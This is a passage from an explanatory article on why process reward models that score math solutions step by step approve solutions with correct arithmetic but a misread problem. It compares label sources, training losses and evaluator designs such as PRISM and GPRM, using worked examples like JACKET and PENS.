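# Why step-scoring evaluators approve mathematical solutions that misread the problem

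## What a step-scoring evaluator does, and two wrong solutions in which every line is true

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out its working step by step and finishes with an answer. A step-scoring evaluator is another model that judges this working one step at a time. Developers use such evaluators to choose among solutions to the same problem and to train the models that write the solutions. Evaluators sometimes approve a solution in which every calculation is right but which answers a different question, mistakes what a number stands for, or leaves out a condition. This may happen because of the labels evaluators learn from, because they see too little of the solution when they score a step, because they don't write out their reasoning before scoring, or because nothing separately checks whether the solver understood the problem. Each explanation leads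 to a different evaluator design.

### How an evaluator scores a step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the solver as a function that takes the problem statement and the steps so far and produces the next step. The solver runs repeatedly until a step contains the final answer. Most researchers divide solutions into steps at line breaks. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, a benchmark for finding errors in such solutions, found the breaks so uneven that they had a language model redivide every solution before anyone marked errors.

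A process reward model (PRM) is an evaluator trained to give each step a number. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe a common arrangement. A special marker follows each step, and at each marker the PRM computes how likely "Yes" and "No" are as the next word. For a question $q$ and steps $s_1, s_2, \dots$, the score of step $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{P(\text{Yes}\mid q, s_1,\dots,s_i)}{P(\text{Yes}\mid q, s_1,\dots,s_i)+P(\text{No}\mid q, s_1,\dots,s_i)}$$

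which always lies between 0 and 1. Whatever stands to the right of the bar is all that the PRM has to go on: the question, and the steps up to and including step $i$. Later steps play no part, because a model of this type processes text from left to right. That is convenient in one respect, since the same PRM can score a half-finished solution while the solver is still writing.

The question, by contrast, is in the input at every step. The formula allows a PRM to compare each step with the question but doesn't require it to. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines a PRM as a function of the solution alone, though this is probably shorthand.

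Some evaluators produce more than numbers. A reasoning critic is usually a general-purpose language model prompted to go through the solution, write an analysis and then give its verdict.

Researchers also disagree about what a PRM's score means. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) read $r_i$ as the probability that step $i$ is correct, given what comes before it. Li and colleagues read it as the probability that the solution, continued from step $i$, will end in the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reserve the name PRM for models that judge the current step, and call a model that predicts eventual success a value model. The two readings often agree, but they differ when a true step leads nowhere or when a good solver would recover from a false one.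 Rollout labels, the most common automatic labels, estimate the chance of eventual success, so a PRM trained on them can easily learn to predict success while its users read its scores as the probability that each step is correct.

### From step scores to a single score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to turn each list of step scores into one number. Three rules are standard for a solution of $n$ steps:

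$$R_{\text{product}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i \qquad R_{\text{lowest}}=\min_{i} r_i \qquad R_{\text{last}}=r_n$$

Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier steps are, because the product is then the probability that the whole solution is free of error. Taking the lowest score means rating a solution by its worst step. Taking the last score suits a value model, whose final score already estimates the whole solution. Some developers average the scores, as Li and colleagues do for their standard PRM.

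Choosing between the product of the step scores and the lowest score often makes little difference to accuracy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used a PRM to pick one of 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and got 78.2% right with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score. The paper notes that the product slightly penalises long solutions, because each extra factor below 1 lowers it. Current practice still varies with the type of scorer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for PRMs trained to classify steps as right or wrong, and the lowest score for PRMs that output real-valued scores.

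However, rules with similar accuracy can choose quite different solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compared the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product and so removes the penalty on length. On 500 competition problems, with the same PRM and the same 32 candidate solutions for each, the two rules picked different solutions 216 times but got similar numbers of answers right, 372 and 369.

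No rule for combining step scores can find a fault that did not affect those scores. Suppose a PRM gives the two lines of a wrong solution 0.97 and 0.95 (invented but ordinary numbers). The product is 0.92, and the lowest and last scores are both 0.95, so the solution looks good under all three rules.

### Selection, training and the reason for scoring steps at all

Developers use these scores in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the solver writes N solutions and developers keep the one the evaluator scores highest. Zhang and colleagues used an N of 8 in their tests, and Uesato and colleagues used 96. In training, the scores serve as rewards. In one method that Uesato and colleagues tried, the solver wrote 96 candidates for each next step and continued from the one with the highest PRM score. They then trained the solver on the solutions built this way.

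The idea of scoring steps grew out of a complaint about checking answers. A solver can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and a check of the answer alone lets the reasoning through. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, measured this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model trained only on whether its answers were right got 23.5% of answers wrong, and a model trained to imitate human working got 22.3% wrong, which is hardly a difference. But among the solutions with right answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% for the answer-trained model and 11.4% for the imitator. (The raters disagreed a good deal, and the ranges around the two figures overlap.)

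Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the idea to harder problems with far more data. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. The PRM trained on these labels chose better solutions than an evaluator trained only on final answers. On recent science and mathematics examinations, choosing from 100 solutions per question, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time and the other evaluator 63.8%. Lightman and colleagues attributed the advantage to step labels showing precisely where a solution went wrong, which an evaluator trained on final answers has to infer.

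The original worry was about right answers with bad reasoning. In the two solutions below, by contrast, every line is true but the answer is wrong. Anyone with an answer key would reject them at once. They become dangerous when there is no key, which is when a user needs an evaluator to choose between solutions.

### JACKET and PENS

**JACKET.** A jacket costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. What was the original price? The solution takes 20% of 80, adds it back and answers 96. The right answer is 100, because if the original price is $p$, then $0.80p = 80$. Taking 20% off 96 dollars leaves 76.80 dollars, not 80.

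In the pens problem, Maya buys 5 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 18 and packs the rest in bags of 6. How many more pens does she need to fill 11 bags? The solution calculates that she has 42 pens left, divides by 6 and gives 7 as the answer. But 7 is the number of bags she can already fill. Filling 11 bags takes 66 pens, so she needs 24 more.

In a variant of PENS, the solution addresses the right question but leaves out the 18 pens that Maya gave away. It subtracts the 60 pens she bought from the 66 she needs and gets 6. Each line belongs to a sensible plan, but the step $60 - 18 = 42$ is missing.

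All eight lines pass a local arithmetic check, which tests whether the calculation in a line is correct but not whether it was the right calculation to make.

| Solution | Line | Local arithmetic check | What the result stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| JACKET | 0.20 × 80 = 16 | passes | a fifth of the sale price (the discount was 20) |
| JACKET | 80 + 16 = 96 | passes | the sale price plus a fifth of itself |
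| PENS | 5 × 12 = 60 | passes | pens bought |
| PENS | 60 − 18 = 42 | passes | pens left |
| PENS | 42 / 6 = 7 | passes | bags she can fill now |
| PENS, missing step | 5 × 12 = 60 | passes | pens bought |
| PENS, missing step | 11 × 6 = 66 | passes | pens in 11 full bags |
| PENS, missing step | 66 − 60 = 6 | passes | pens needed if she had given none away |

The line that states the answer contains no calculation, so the check has nothing to test there. More accurate calculation would not help either. Uesato and colleagues let their solver call a calculator while it wrote, which guards against arithmetic errors, but a calculator would still return 16 and 96 for JACKET.

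A cruder test is to check whether the solution uses every number in the problem. This would flag PENS, which never uses the 11, and its variant, which never uses the 18. But it would miss JACKET, which uses every number, and it would wrongly flag correct solutions to any problem that includes irrelevant numbers.

Some missing steps are easier to spot than others. Zheng deletes a necessary step from a finished solution and leaves the rest, including the final answer, unchanged. If we removed $60 - 18 = 42$ from a correct solution of PENS this way, the last line would still read $66 - 42 = 24$. The 42 would be unexplained, so a careful reader could spot the gap without looking at the problem. In the variant of PENS, the later lines are consistent with the omission, so a reader can find it only by checking the problem statement.

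### Four kinds of conceptual error

A conceptual error concerns what the solver calculates, or why. There are four kinds:

- a wrong question, as in PENS;
- a misread quantity, as in JACKET, where the solution takes 20% of the sale price as though it were the original price;
- a dropped or invented condition, as in the variant of PENS;
- an unsuitable concept, such as using the formula for a circle's area to find its circumference.

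The first three are misreadings, that is, errors about the problem statement. An unsuitable concept is an error about mathematics.

The errors in the list can be hard to tell apart, because different errors can produce the same written solution. Whoever wrote the two lines of the JACKET solution may have overlooked the word "after". Or they may have understood that 80 dollars was the reduced price but believed that adding 20% undoes taking 20% off, in which case the error is an unsuitable concept.

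Zheng and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with ProcessBench. They count a step as wrong if it contains any of four kinds of error, and they say the list is not exhaustive. Mathematical errors are wrong calculations, algebra or uses of formulas. Logical errors include invalid deductions and unwarranted assumptions. Conceptual errors are a "misunderstanding or misapplication of mathematical or problem concepts", and completeness errors are missing conditions, constraints or justifications. But Zheng and colleagues did not ask their annotators to classify each error, because they judged that task intractable.

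Others have sorted errors anyway, using a language model to propose labels and people to check at least some of them. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape and colleagues, 2025) has a category called problem comprehension, which includes computing an area when asked for a perimeter. *AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) has a similar category called prompt misinterpretation. The table gives the nearest match in each scheme, though some are debatable.

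| Kind of error | Zheng and colleagues | Barua and colleagues | Yari and Koto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong question | conceptual | problem comprehension | prompt misinterpretation |
| Misread quantity | conceptual | problem comprehension | prompt misinterpretation |
| Dropped condition | completeness | problem comprehension | prompt misinterpretation or constraint error |
| Invented condition | logical | problem comprehension | prompt misinterpretation or modeling error |
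| Unsuitable concept | conceptual, or mathematical if it is a formula | conceptual | conceptual |

When comparing results across papers, it matters that "conceptual" is narrower in ProcessBench than in the four-way list above, whose entries are spread over all four of ProcessBench's kinds of error. A benchmark can also have many categories without having one for misreadings. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) has nine, including prerequisite sensitivity, which covers missing conditions, and domain consistency, which covers using a theory that holds elsewhere but not in the case at hand. None is devoted to answering the wrong question or misreading a quantity.

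### Finding the first error

ProcessBench gives an evaluator a problem and a solution and requires it to return the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. It stops at the earliest error because correctness is hard to define after that. If a solver finds $x = 2$ when it should be 3, the next line may follow from $x = 2$ by valid algebra, and it is unclear whether that line should count as right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues also had their labellers stop at the first wrong step for most of their data.

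A PRM produces scores and not positions, so its users need a conversion. The usual one is a threshold, with the first step to fall below it counting as the error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* chooses the threshold that works best on one part of ProcessBench and applies it to the rest. Gadetsky and colleagues have a more principled version, in which the probability that the first error is at step $j$ equals

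$$(1-r_j)\prod_{i<j} r_i$$

and the probability of no error at all is the product of every score. With the invented scores of 0.97 and 0.95, the formula puts the first error at line 1 with probability 0.03 and at line 2 with probability 0.05, and leaves 0.92 for a correct solution.

Where the first error falls in JACKET depends on how strictly one reads a bare equation. The equation $0.20 \times 80 = 16$ is true as arithmetic but false as a statement of the discount. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark a step if what it expresses is incorrect, or if the solver could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it. Lightman and colleagues required a step to be appropriate in context as well as correct. Under either instruction, line 1 is the natural place to mark, because a fifth of the sale price doesn't help find the original price.

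PENS is stranger because its first error is the last line, which gives 7 as the answer. The first two lines belong in any good solution, and even the third does no harm, since a solver could go straight on from it to the right answer: with 7 bags filled, 4 remain, and 4 × 6 = 24. A PRM would therefore be right to score all three calculations highly, whether its scores mean step correctness or the chance of success. Whether it catches the error depends on how it scores the last line, which has no calculation to check and can be tested only by comparing the answer with the question.

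In the variant, the error is at $66 - 60 = 6$. The evaluator can't score a step that isn't written, so it must apply any penalty for the missing step to the first line that depends on it.

Even experts sometimes let a wrong solution through. At least three annotators with doctoral-level training examined each solution for ProcessBench, using a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions because the annotators could not agree. They also discarded the fewer than 1% that had a wrong final answer but no error the annotators could find. Some of those may reflect a mistake in the answer key. Others may be the solutions that are hardest to fault line by line, and if so, the benchmark is slightly easier than the full set of solutions it was drawn from.

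### False positives

A false positive is a wrong step, or a wrong solution, that the evaluator approves. Lightman and colleagues, among others, also use the term for a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning and so passes an answer check. ProcessBench measures false positives only indirectly. It measures accuracy separately on solutions with an error and solutions without one, then takes the harmonic mean of the two figures, called the F1 score, so that an evaluator cannot do well by approving everything. Zhang and colleagues report that a PRM trained on the human labels from OpenAI approved 95.3% of the correct GSM8K solutions but found the exact first error in only 53.1% of the wrong ones, for an F1 of 68.2. The remaining 46.9% of wrong solutions includes some that the PRM approved and some in which it flagged the wrong line.

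Lightman and colleagues show some false positives of their best PRM, and one resembles JACKET. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. What is the probability that the bags end up with the same contents? The solution counts 5 × 6 = 30 possible outcomes, finds five favourable ones because there are five colours, and answers 5/30 = 1/6. The arithmetic is correct, but after Alice's move Bob has two balls of the colour she chose and can return either, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

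In another of their examples, the solver moves a term across an equation and forgets to remove it from the original side. A line-by-line check would catch this algebra slip, but the PRM approved it too. Evaluators evidently miss algebra errors as well as misreadings. Measuring which they miss more often requires benchmarks that score each type separately, and ProcessBench does not label error types.

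## The view that training labels teach evaluators to overrate plausible steps

Some researchers trace the failure to training. A PRM can compare $0.20 \times 80 = 16$ with the words "after a 20% discount", but it learns to do so only if the comparison helps predict the labels in its training data. If those labels often mark misread steps as good, or if misread steps are so rare that ignoring them barely affects how well it predicts the labels overall, the PRM can do well in training by checking something easier, such as the arithmetic.

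The best evidence for this view is an experiment in which only the labels changed. Zhang and colleagues labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollout labels and once by asking a large language model to judge each step, and trained a PRM on each set. The PRM trained on rollout labels reached an average F1 of 40.1 on ProcessBench, and the one trained on the language model's judgments reached 46.5. A third PRM, trained on 264,000 solutions labelled by people, reached 56.5 with less than a third of the data, though here the solutions differed too. If labels matter this much, the natural response is to keep the ordinary PRM, which is fast and needs little compute, and improve the labels it is trained on.

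### Human labels: PRM800K

PRM800K is the set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative, and by these criteria the first line of JACKET should be negative too.

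The choice of solutions matters as much as the labelling rule. In a short first phase, which supplied about 5% of the data, labellers rated several alternatives for each next step. In the second, they rated complete solutions, mostly ones that the current PRM scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these high-scoring wrong solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected ten rounds of labels in this phase and retrained the PRM between rounds.

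This procedure is designed to find false positives. If an early PRM approved solutions like JACKET, they would have been among the first to be labelled. PRM800K therefore probably contains a fair number of misreadings, but they can't be counted from the labels, because a negative label records that a step is wrong and not why. The procedure did not remove the problem, since the best PRM trained on these labels still approved the solution about coloured balls described earlier.

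### Rollout labels: Math-Shepherd

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic test of whether a step can still lead to the right answer. A model called the completer continues the solution from that step $N$ times, and a program compares each final answer with the answer key. If $k$ of the $N$ continuations are right, the step gets one of two labels:

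$$y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k \geq 1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = 0\end{cases} \qquad\qquad y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

Suppose the completer continues JACKET eight times from its first line. Five continuations end at 96, and the other three correct the misreading by using 80 dollars as the reduced price and end at 100. The hard label is 1, the same as a correct first step would get. The soft label is 0.375, which marks the step as doubtful. But a correct first step in a difficult problem could also get 0.375 if the completer often made mistakes later, so the soft label alone doesn't show whether the step is wrong.

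The hard rule also becomes more lenient as $N$ grows. If each continuation independently has probability $p$ of correcting the misreading, the step gets a good label with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.1$, this is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations but less accurate with more, and they suggest that false positives were the reason. Soft labels moved closer to the human ones as $N$ grew. They still trained on hard labels, with eight continuations, because these were simpler to use and the resulting PRMs performed about equally well.

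A stronger completer can make the labels less accurate, since it is more likely to notice the mistake and recover. Rollout labels are still correct for PENS because the wrong line is the last one, which leaves nothing to continue. The label depends only on whether 7 is correct, so the line gets 0. The rule mislabels misreadings that come early enough for the completer to correct them.

One of Zhang and colleagues' results complicates the case for blaming rollout labels in particular. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on their rollout labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels (74.0 against 68.2), though it did far worse on olympiad problems (19.4 against 50.7). GSM8K consists of word problems much like JACKET and PENS, where misreadings probably matter most. The PRM trained on human labels may have done worse there because those labels covered only competition problems from MATH.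 But F1 counts every kind of error, so these scores don't show which PRM was better at catching misreadings.

To fix this, Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only when the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was. This kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on it did roughly as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. For JACKET, a judge that spotted the misreading would place the error at line 1, while the hard labels would place it later, so the filter would discard the solution. This removes both a wrong label and an example of a misreading from the training data.

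### Imbalance and cross-entropy

Even accurate labels can bias an evaluator towards approval if most of them are positive. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are. A wrong solution usually has several good steps before its first bad one, so most steps can be correct even when most solutions are wrong.

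Both figures come from Lightman and colleagues, and they depend heavily on how the data was collected. In the first phase, 85.1% of solutions ended correctly, compared with 14.2% overall, and 58.6% of steps were correct, compared with 73.1% overall. The second phase selected wrong solutions, and labeling stopped at the first error, so later mistakes weren't counted. The 14.2% therefore doesn't measure how often solvers succeed. The 73.1% is the important number for training a PRM, because a PRM learns from steps.

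The usual training loss is cross-entropy. For a step with label $y$ (1 if correct, 0 if not) and score $r$, it is

$$L = -y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r)$$

If a PRM gives the same score $r$ to a group of steps it can't tell apart, and a share $\pi$ of them is correct, its average loss is $-\pi\log r-(1-\pi)\log(1-r)$, which is lowest at $r=\pi$. A PRM that had learned only the share of correct steps in PRM800K would therefore score every step 0.731 and, with a threshold of 0.5, approve them all.

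A real PRM has some evidence about each step, but that evidence has to outweigh those starting odds of 0.731 to 0.269, or about 2.7 to 1 in favour of approval. If a step has a feature that is twice as common among wrong steps as among correct ones, the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1, and the step still passes with a score of 0.58.

Misreadings are even harder for a PRM to learn to spot, because they may be rare among steps whose arithmetic is right. If 950 of 1,000 such steps are correct and 50 rest on a misreading, a PRM that checks only arithmetic would give them all a score of 0.95, for an average loss of 0.20. If half of the steps were misreadings, its best score for them all would be 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. Learning to spot the misreadings would lower the loss in both cases, but by much less in the first.

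Cross-entropy is therefore working correctly here, because 0.95 is the right probability for a PRM that detects only the arithmetic. Raising the threshold would correct a general bias towards approval, but it would not separate 50 misread steps from 950 good ones with the same score. Separating them requires training that changes what the PRM detects.

### PRISM: learning from comparisons

PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, teaches a PRM to compare steps. Each example consists of a question, some earlier steps and two possible next steps, one right and one wrong. With scores $r^{+}$ and $r^{-}$ for the two, the contrastive loss is

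$$L = -\log\sigma(r^{+}-r^{-}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The contrastive loss depends only on the gap between the right step's score and the wrong step's. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy pushes the 0.80 hard towards 0. Agrawal and colleagues argue that this can also suppress the good reasoning that the two steps share, whereas the contrastive loss just widens the gap. Every pair has one right step and one wrong one, which removes the imbalance between the two kinds.

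PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and used it as the wrong next step. For example, the final root of a quadratic equation is correct but premature if it appears before the simplifications that lead to it. This increased the total to roughly 220,000 pairs without any new human labels. They then trained on easy pairs before hard ones, measuring difficulty by the gap between the PRM's own scores.

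They started from a PRM that Zhang and colleagues had released and tested each version on PRMBench:

| Further training | Wrong steps approved | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Contrastive loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| The same, from easy to hard | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs including later steps | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM: contrastive loss, the same 132,000 pairs, from easy to hard | 47.1% | 12.7% |

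The false-positive rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%. The new loss and the extra pairs each had little effect alone, and the effect of the extra pairs was the smaller of the two.

For every 100 wrong steps in the test, PRISM approves 22 fewer than the original PRM but rejects about 50 more correct steps. This estimate uses a ratio of about six correct steps for every wrong one, which is implied by the precision figures that Agrawal and colleagues report. They consider the exchange a good one because they expect false positives to do more lasting harm when a PRM selects solutions. They also find that PRISM offers a better trade-off than the original PRM across a range of thresholds, so it has not simply become stricter. On ProcessBench, however, PRISM brought little overall gain, as F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench.

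The later steps used as wrong steps in these pairs almost certainly include no misreadings, unless the solution they come from misreads the problem. A correct solution of JACKET might let $p$ be the original price, write $0.80p = 80$ and conclude that $p = 100$. PRISM could present $p = 100$ as a wrong second line, even though it is true and answers the right question. Its only fault is that it comes too early, so the PRM learns from this pair about the order of an argument, not the meaning of the problem.

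The gains on PRMBench fit this account. After the last round of training, the score for detecting circular logic, where an argument assumes what it is meant to show, rose from 55.0 to 66.0. The score for missing conditions rose from 57.7 to 62.4, while domain consistency barely changed, from 66.3 to 67.1. PRISM might well help with a solution of PENS in which the number 42 appears without explanation, but it is less useful when the solver forgets the 18 pens and writes later lines that fit the omission.

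The 26,000 pairs built from human labels may include some misreadings. But Agrawal and colleagues discard any pair in which the PRM already scores the wrong step above the right one, because they consider such pairs too hard to learn from reliably. If the PRM scores $0.20 \times 80 = 16$ above $0.80p = 80$ as a first step for JACKET, this rule discards the pair that would correct the error.

The contrastive loss itself does not prevent training on misreadings. One could write thousands of pairs like the one for JACKET, in which both steps are arithmetically correct but only one fits the problem, train the PRM on them, and then test it on misreadings of new problems. This would test the training explanation much more directly than PRISM does.

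### Repairing rollout labels

Another approach is to correct the labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each successful continuation reached the right answer by explicitly correcting the step under test. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. In the JACKET example, all three successful continuations would count as failures if each one included the correction that 80 dollars was the reduced price, and the hard label would change from 1 to 0. However, a continuation that started again with $0.80p = 80$ without an explicit correction might still count as a success.

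This correction raised the labels' accuracy against PRM800K's human labels from 66.5% to 69.3% with the completer they later used, so nearly a third still disagreed.

Xie and colleagues deal with the remaining errors during training. They train a PRM, have it rescore its own training data, and replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 with corrected ones and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. Zhang and colleagues got about the same score from human labels.

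Relabelling works well if the wrong labels are scattered roughly at random, because the PRM can learn the general pattern and override the exceptions. Wrong labels on misreadings may not be scattered this way. Suppose the correction gives the first line of JACKET its proper label of 0, but the PRM has learned to give correct arithmetic high scores and scores the line 0.95. The difference exceeds 0.3, so the procedure replaces the right label with a wrong one.

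In the paper's main example of a repaired false positive, a solution claims that 481 is prime, though it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gives the step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gives it 35.8. That is a clear improvement, but unlike a misreading, this error can be spotted without reading the problem.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, avoid the need to treat a step as good just because the solution later recovers. Their PRM estimates two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that the step introduces an error into a sound solution, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs an earlier error. The probability that the solution is sound after step $t$ is then

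$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\beta_t, \qquad g_0=1$$

If the first line of JACKET has $\alpha_1 = 0.9$, the probability falls to 0.10. If the next line rereads the problem, with $\alpha_2 = 0.05$ and $\beta_2 = 0.8$, the probability rises to about 0.82. So when a solution ends correctly, the PRM can still learn from it that the first line was wrong.

A PRM can also learn from solutions for which only the correctness of the final answer is known. JACKET as originally written ends in the wrong answer, 96, so some step must have introduced an error. But if the PRM gives every line about the same low error probability, training raises them all by about the same amount, and the PRM doesn't learn which line contains the misreading. Gan and colleagues trained a PRM on a fifth of PRM800K and a larger set of such solutions. It beat the PRM from Zhang and colleagues by 5.6% on average when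 guiding a search through partial solutions and by 2.1% in reinforcement learning. These figures measure how well the solver does with the PRM's help, so the gain could have come from catching any kind of error.

### Labels that separate calculation from consistency

When each step has a single label, an evaluator can mistake good arithmetic for correctness. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) train a PRM called PathFinder-PRM to first judge each step separately for mathematical errors, such as wrong calculations or formulas, and for consistency errors, which include conflicts with the question. The PRM then takes both judgements as input and scores the step. Ideally, the first line of JACKET would pass on mathematics, fail on consistency and get a low score.

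Of the training methods described here, this one comes closest to naming the problem, but its labels may be looser than the definition suggests. In describing their training data, Pala and colleagues define consistency as agreement with earlier steps and with the mathematical domain, and don't mention the question. They had a language model classify the error in each step that PRM800K marks as wrong, and they discarded the example if the model found no error. The PRM would therefore not be trained on any misreading that the language model missed.

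PathFinder-PRM scored 67.7 on PRMBench, compared with 65.5 for the PRM from Zhang and colleagues, after training on less than a third as many examples. It scored lower on ProcessBench, with an F1 of 69.5 against 73.5. When Pala and colleagues merged the two error types into one, the PRMBench score fell only to 67.3. When they had the PRM predict everything at once, instead of detecting errors before scoring, the score fell to 64.9. Most of the benefit seems to come from detecting errors first, and very little from separating the two types. But PRMBench has no category for misreadings, so the separation could matter more for misreadings than these scores show.

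### Do labellers inherit the misreading?

All of this assumes that a person or model can supply correct labels. But a labeller who reads a solution line by line may adopt the solver's mistake. Anyone who accepts $0.20 \times 80 = 16$ as the discount will find nothing wrong with $80 + 16 = 96$.

OpenAI's instructions for PRM800K somewhat encouraged this sort of reading. Labellers had to decide whether a step fitted the steps before it, and to reject any step that took more than about 30 seconds to verify. But they also had to reject steps that attempted something unreasonable for the problem, and a final answer had to be correct and complete.

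One worked example in the instructions resembles PENS. A solution to $x^2+x=0$ factors the equation, divides by $x$ assuming $x \neq 0$, and answers $-1$. The instructions call for accepting the first two steps, since neither states anything false, and rejecting the answer because it omits $x=0$. Someone following them would accept the three calculations in PENS and reject the last line. Such human labels can teach a PRM to check the answer against the question.

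Lightman and colleagues also showed labellers the correct final answer, which a PRM doesn't have when it scores a new solution. They did this partly because the answer could help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. Someone who had approved both lines of JACKET would see 96 in the solution and 100 on the screen. If they went back and found the mistake, they would give line 1 the negative label. If they didn't find it, they would have to reject the answer line, and their labels would train the PRM to approve the misreading and reject only the conclusion. The objection is therefore partly right, because a labeller who sees the correct answer can't approve the whole solution but can still mark the error in the wrong place.

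A full reference solution would help more, because it contains the right reading of the problem as well as the right answer. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers towards one method. In *SPARE*, Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych accept that risk and use a language model to label the steps. For each step, the model finds the relevant sentences in the question and the matching steps in a reference solution, explains whether the step is correct, and can name the type of error, such as a comprehension error. For JACKET, it could compare the first line with both the phrase "after a 20% discount" and the equation $0.80p = 80$.

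The effect on selecting solutions was small. Choosing from 20 solutions to each GSM8K problem, a PRM trained on these labels was right 80.0% of the time, compared with 79.7% for an evaluator trained only on final answers. On MATH problems, the figures were 20.9% and 20.2%.

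## The view that evaluators see too little of the solution at once

Better labels help only if the evaluator's input includes what makes a step right or wrong. An ordinary PRM scores each step from the question and the steps so far. Some researchers think this is too little information, because the fault in a step may lie in how the solver uses it next.

In PENS, the line $42/6 = 7$ is a sensible step, since a solver could go on from 7 full bags to the right answer. Only the next line, which gives 7 as the answer, shows that the solver has mistaken full bags for missing pens. Similarly, the first line of JACKET, $0.20 \times 80 = 16$, could be a calculation the solver never uses, and its role becomes clear only when the solver adds the 16 to the sale price. The obvious remedy is to show the evaluator the whole solution whenever it judges a step.

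However, missing context can explain why a PRM puts an error in the wrong place, but it is a weaker explanation for why a PRM approves a whole solution. By the time an ordinary PRM scores the last line of PENS, its input contains the question and every step, which is all it needs to reject the answer. A low score there would give the whole solution a low score whether the developer multiplies the scores, takes the lowest or takes the last. If the PRM approves that line, a lack of later steps can't be the reason. The same is true of $66 - 60 = 6$ in the variant, because the question already mentions the 18 pens that the solver has ignored.

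Under some definitions of correctness, later steps don't affect whether earlier ones are correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the question and the steps so far as a unit, and once that unit contains an error, every longer version of it does too. By this definition, the three calculations in PENS are correct whatever follows them. But the definition assumes that a solver never repairs a mistake, and many current models correct themselves.

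### GPRM: judging each step with the whole solution in view

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, propose the fullest version of the remedy, the Global Perspective Process Reward Model. Its input for step $i$ is

$$X_i = (Q, \mathcal{H}_i, s_i, \mathcal{F}_i)$$

where $Q$ is the question, $\mathcal{H}_i$ is the earlier steps together with GPRM's own verdict on each, $s_i$ is the current step and $\mathcal{F}_i$ is all the later steps. GPRM writes an analysis that ends in a verdict of correct or incorrect. It then adds this verdict to the history and moves on to the next step. The analysis always consists of four checks. The last column below shows what they should find in the third line of PENS.

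| Check | What it tests | $42/6 = 7$ in PENS |
|---|---|---|
| Look back | agreement with earlier steps | passes, since 42 comes from the line before |
| Self-check | the step's own logic and calculation | passes |
| Look ahead | whether later steps make reasonable use of it | fails, since the next line gives 7 as the answer |
| Alignment with the problem | whether the step still serves the question | doubtful, since the question asks for pens and 7 counts bags |

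GPRM could therefore reject PENS one line before there are grounds for an ordinary PRM to do so. The first error in PENS is the last line, so this rejection would come before any error, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wants.

### Training by planted errors, then by reinforcement

GPRM is trained in two stages. In the first, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues took 80,000 worked solutions and used a much larger model, the teacher, to insert an error in one step of each and carry its effects through the later steps. The teacher then wrote the four-part analysis. If its verdict disagreed with the known label, they prompted it to correct itself and analyse the step again.

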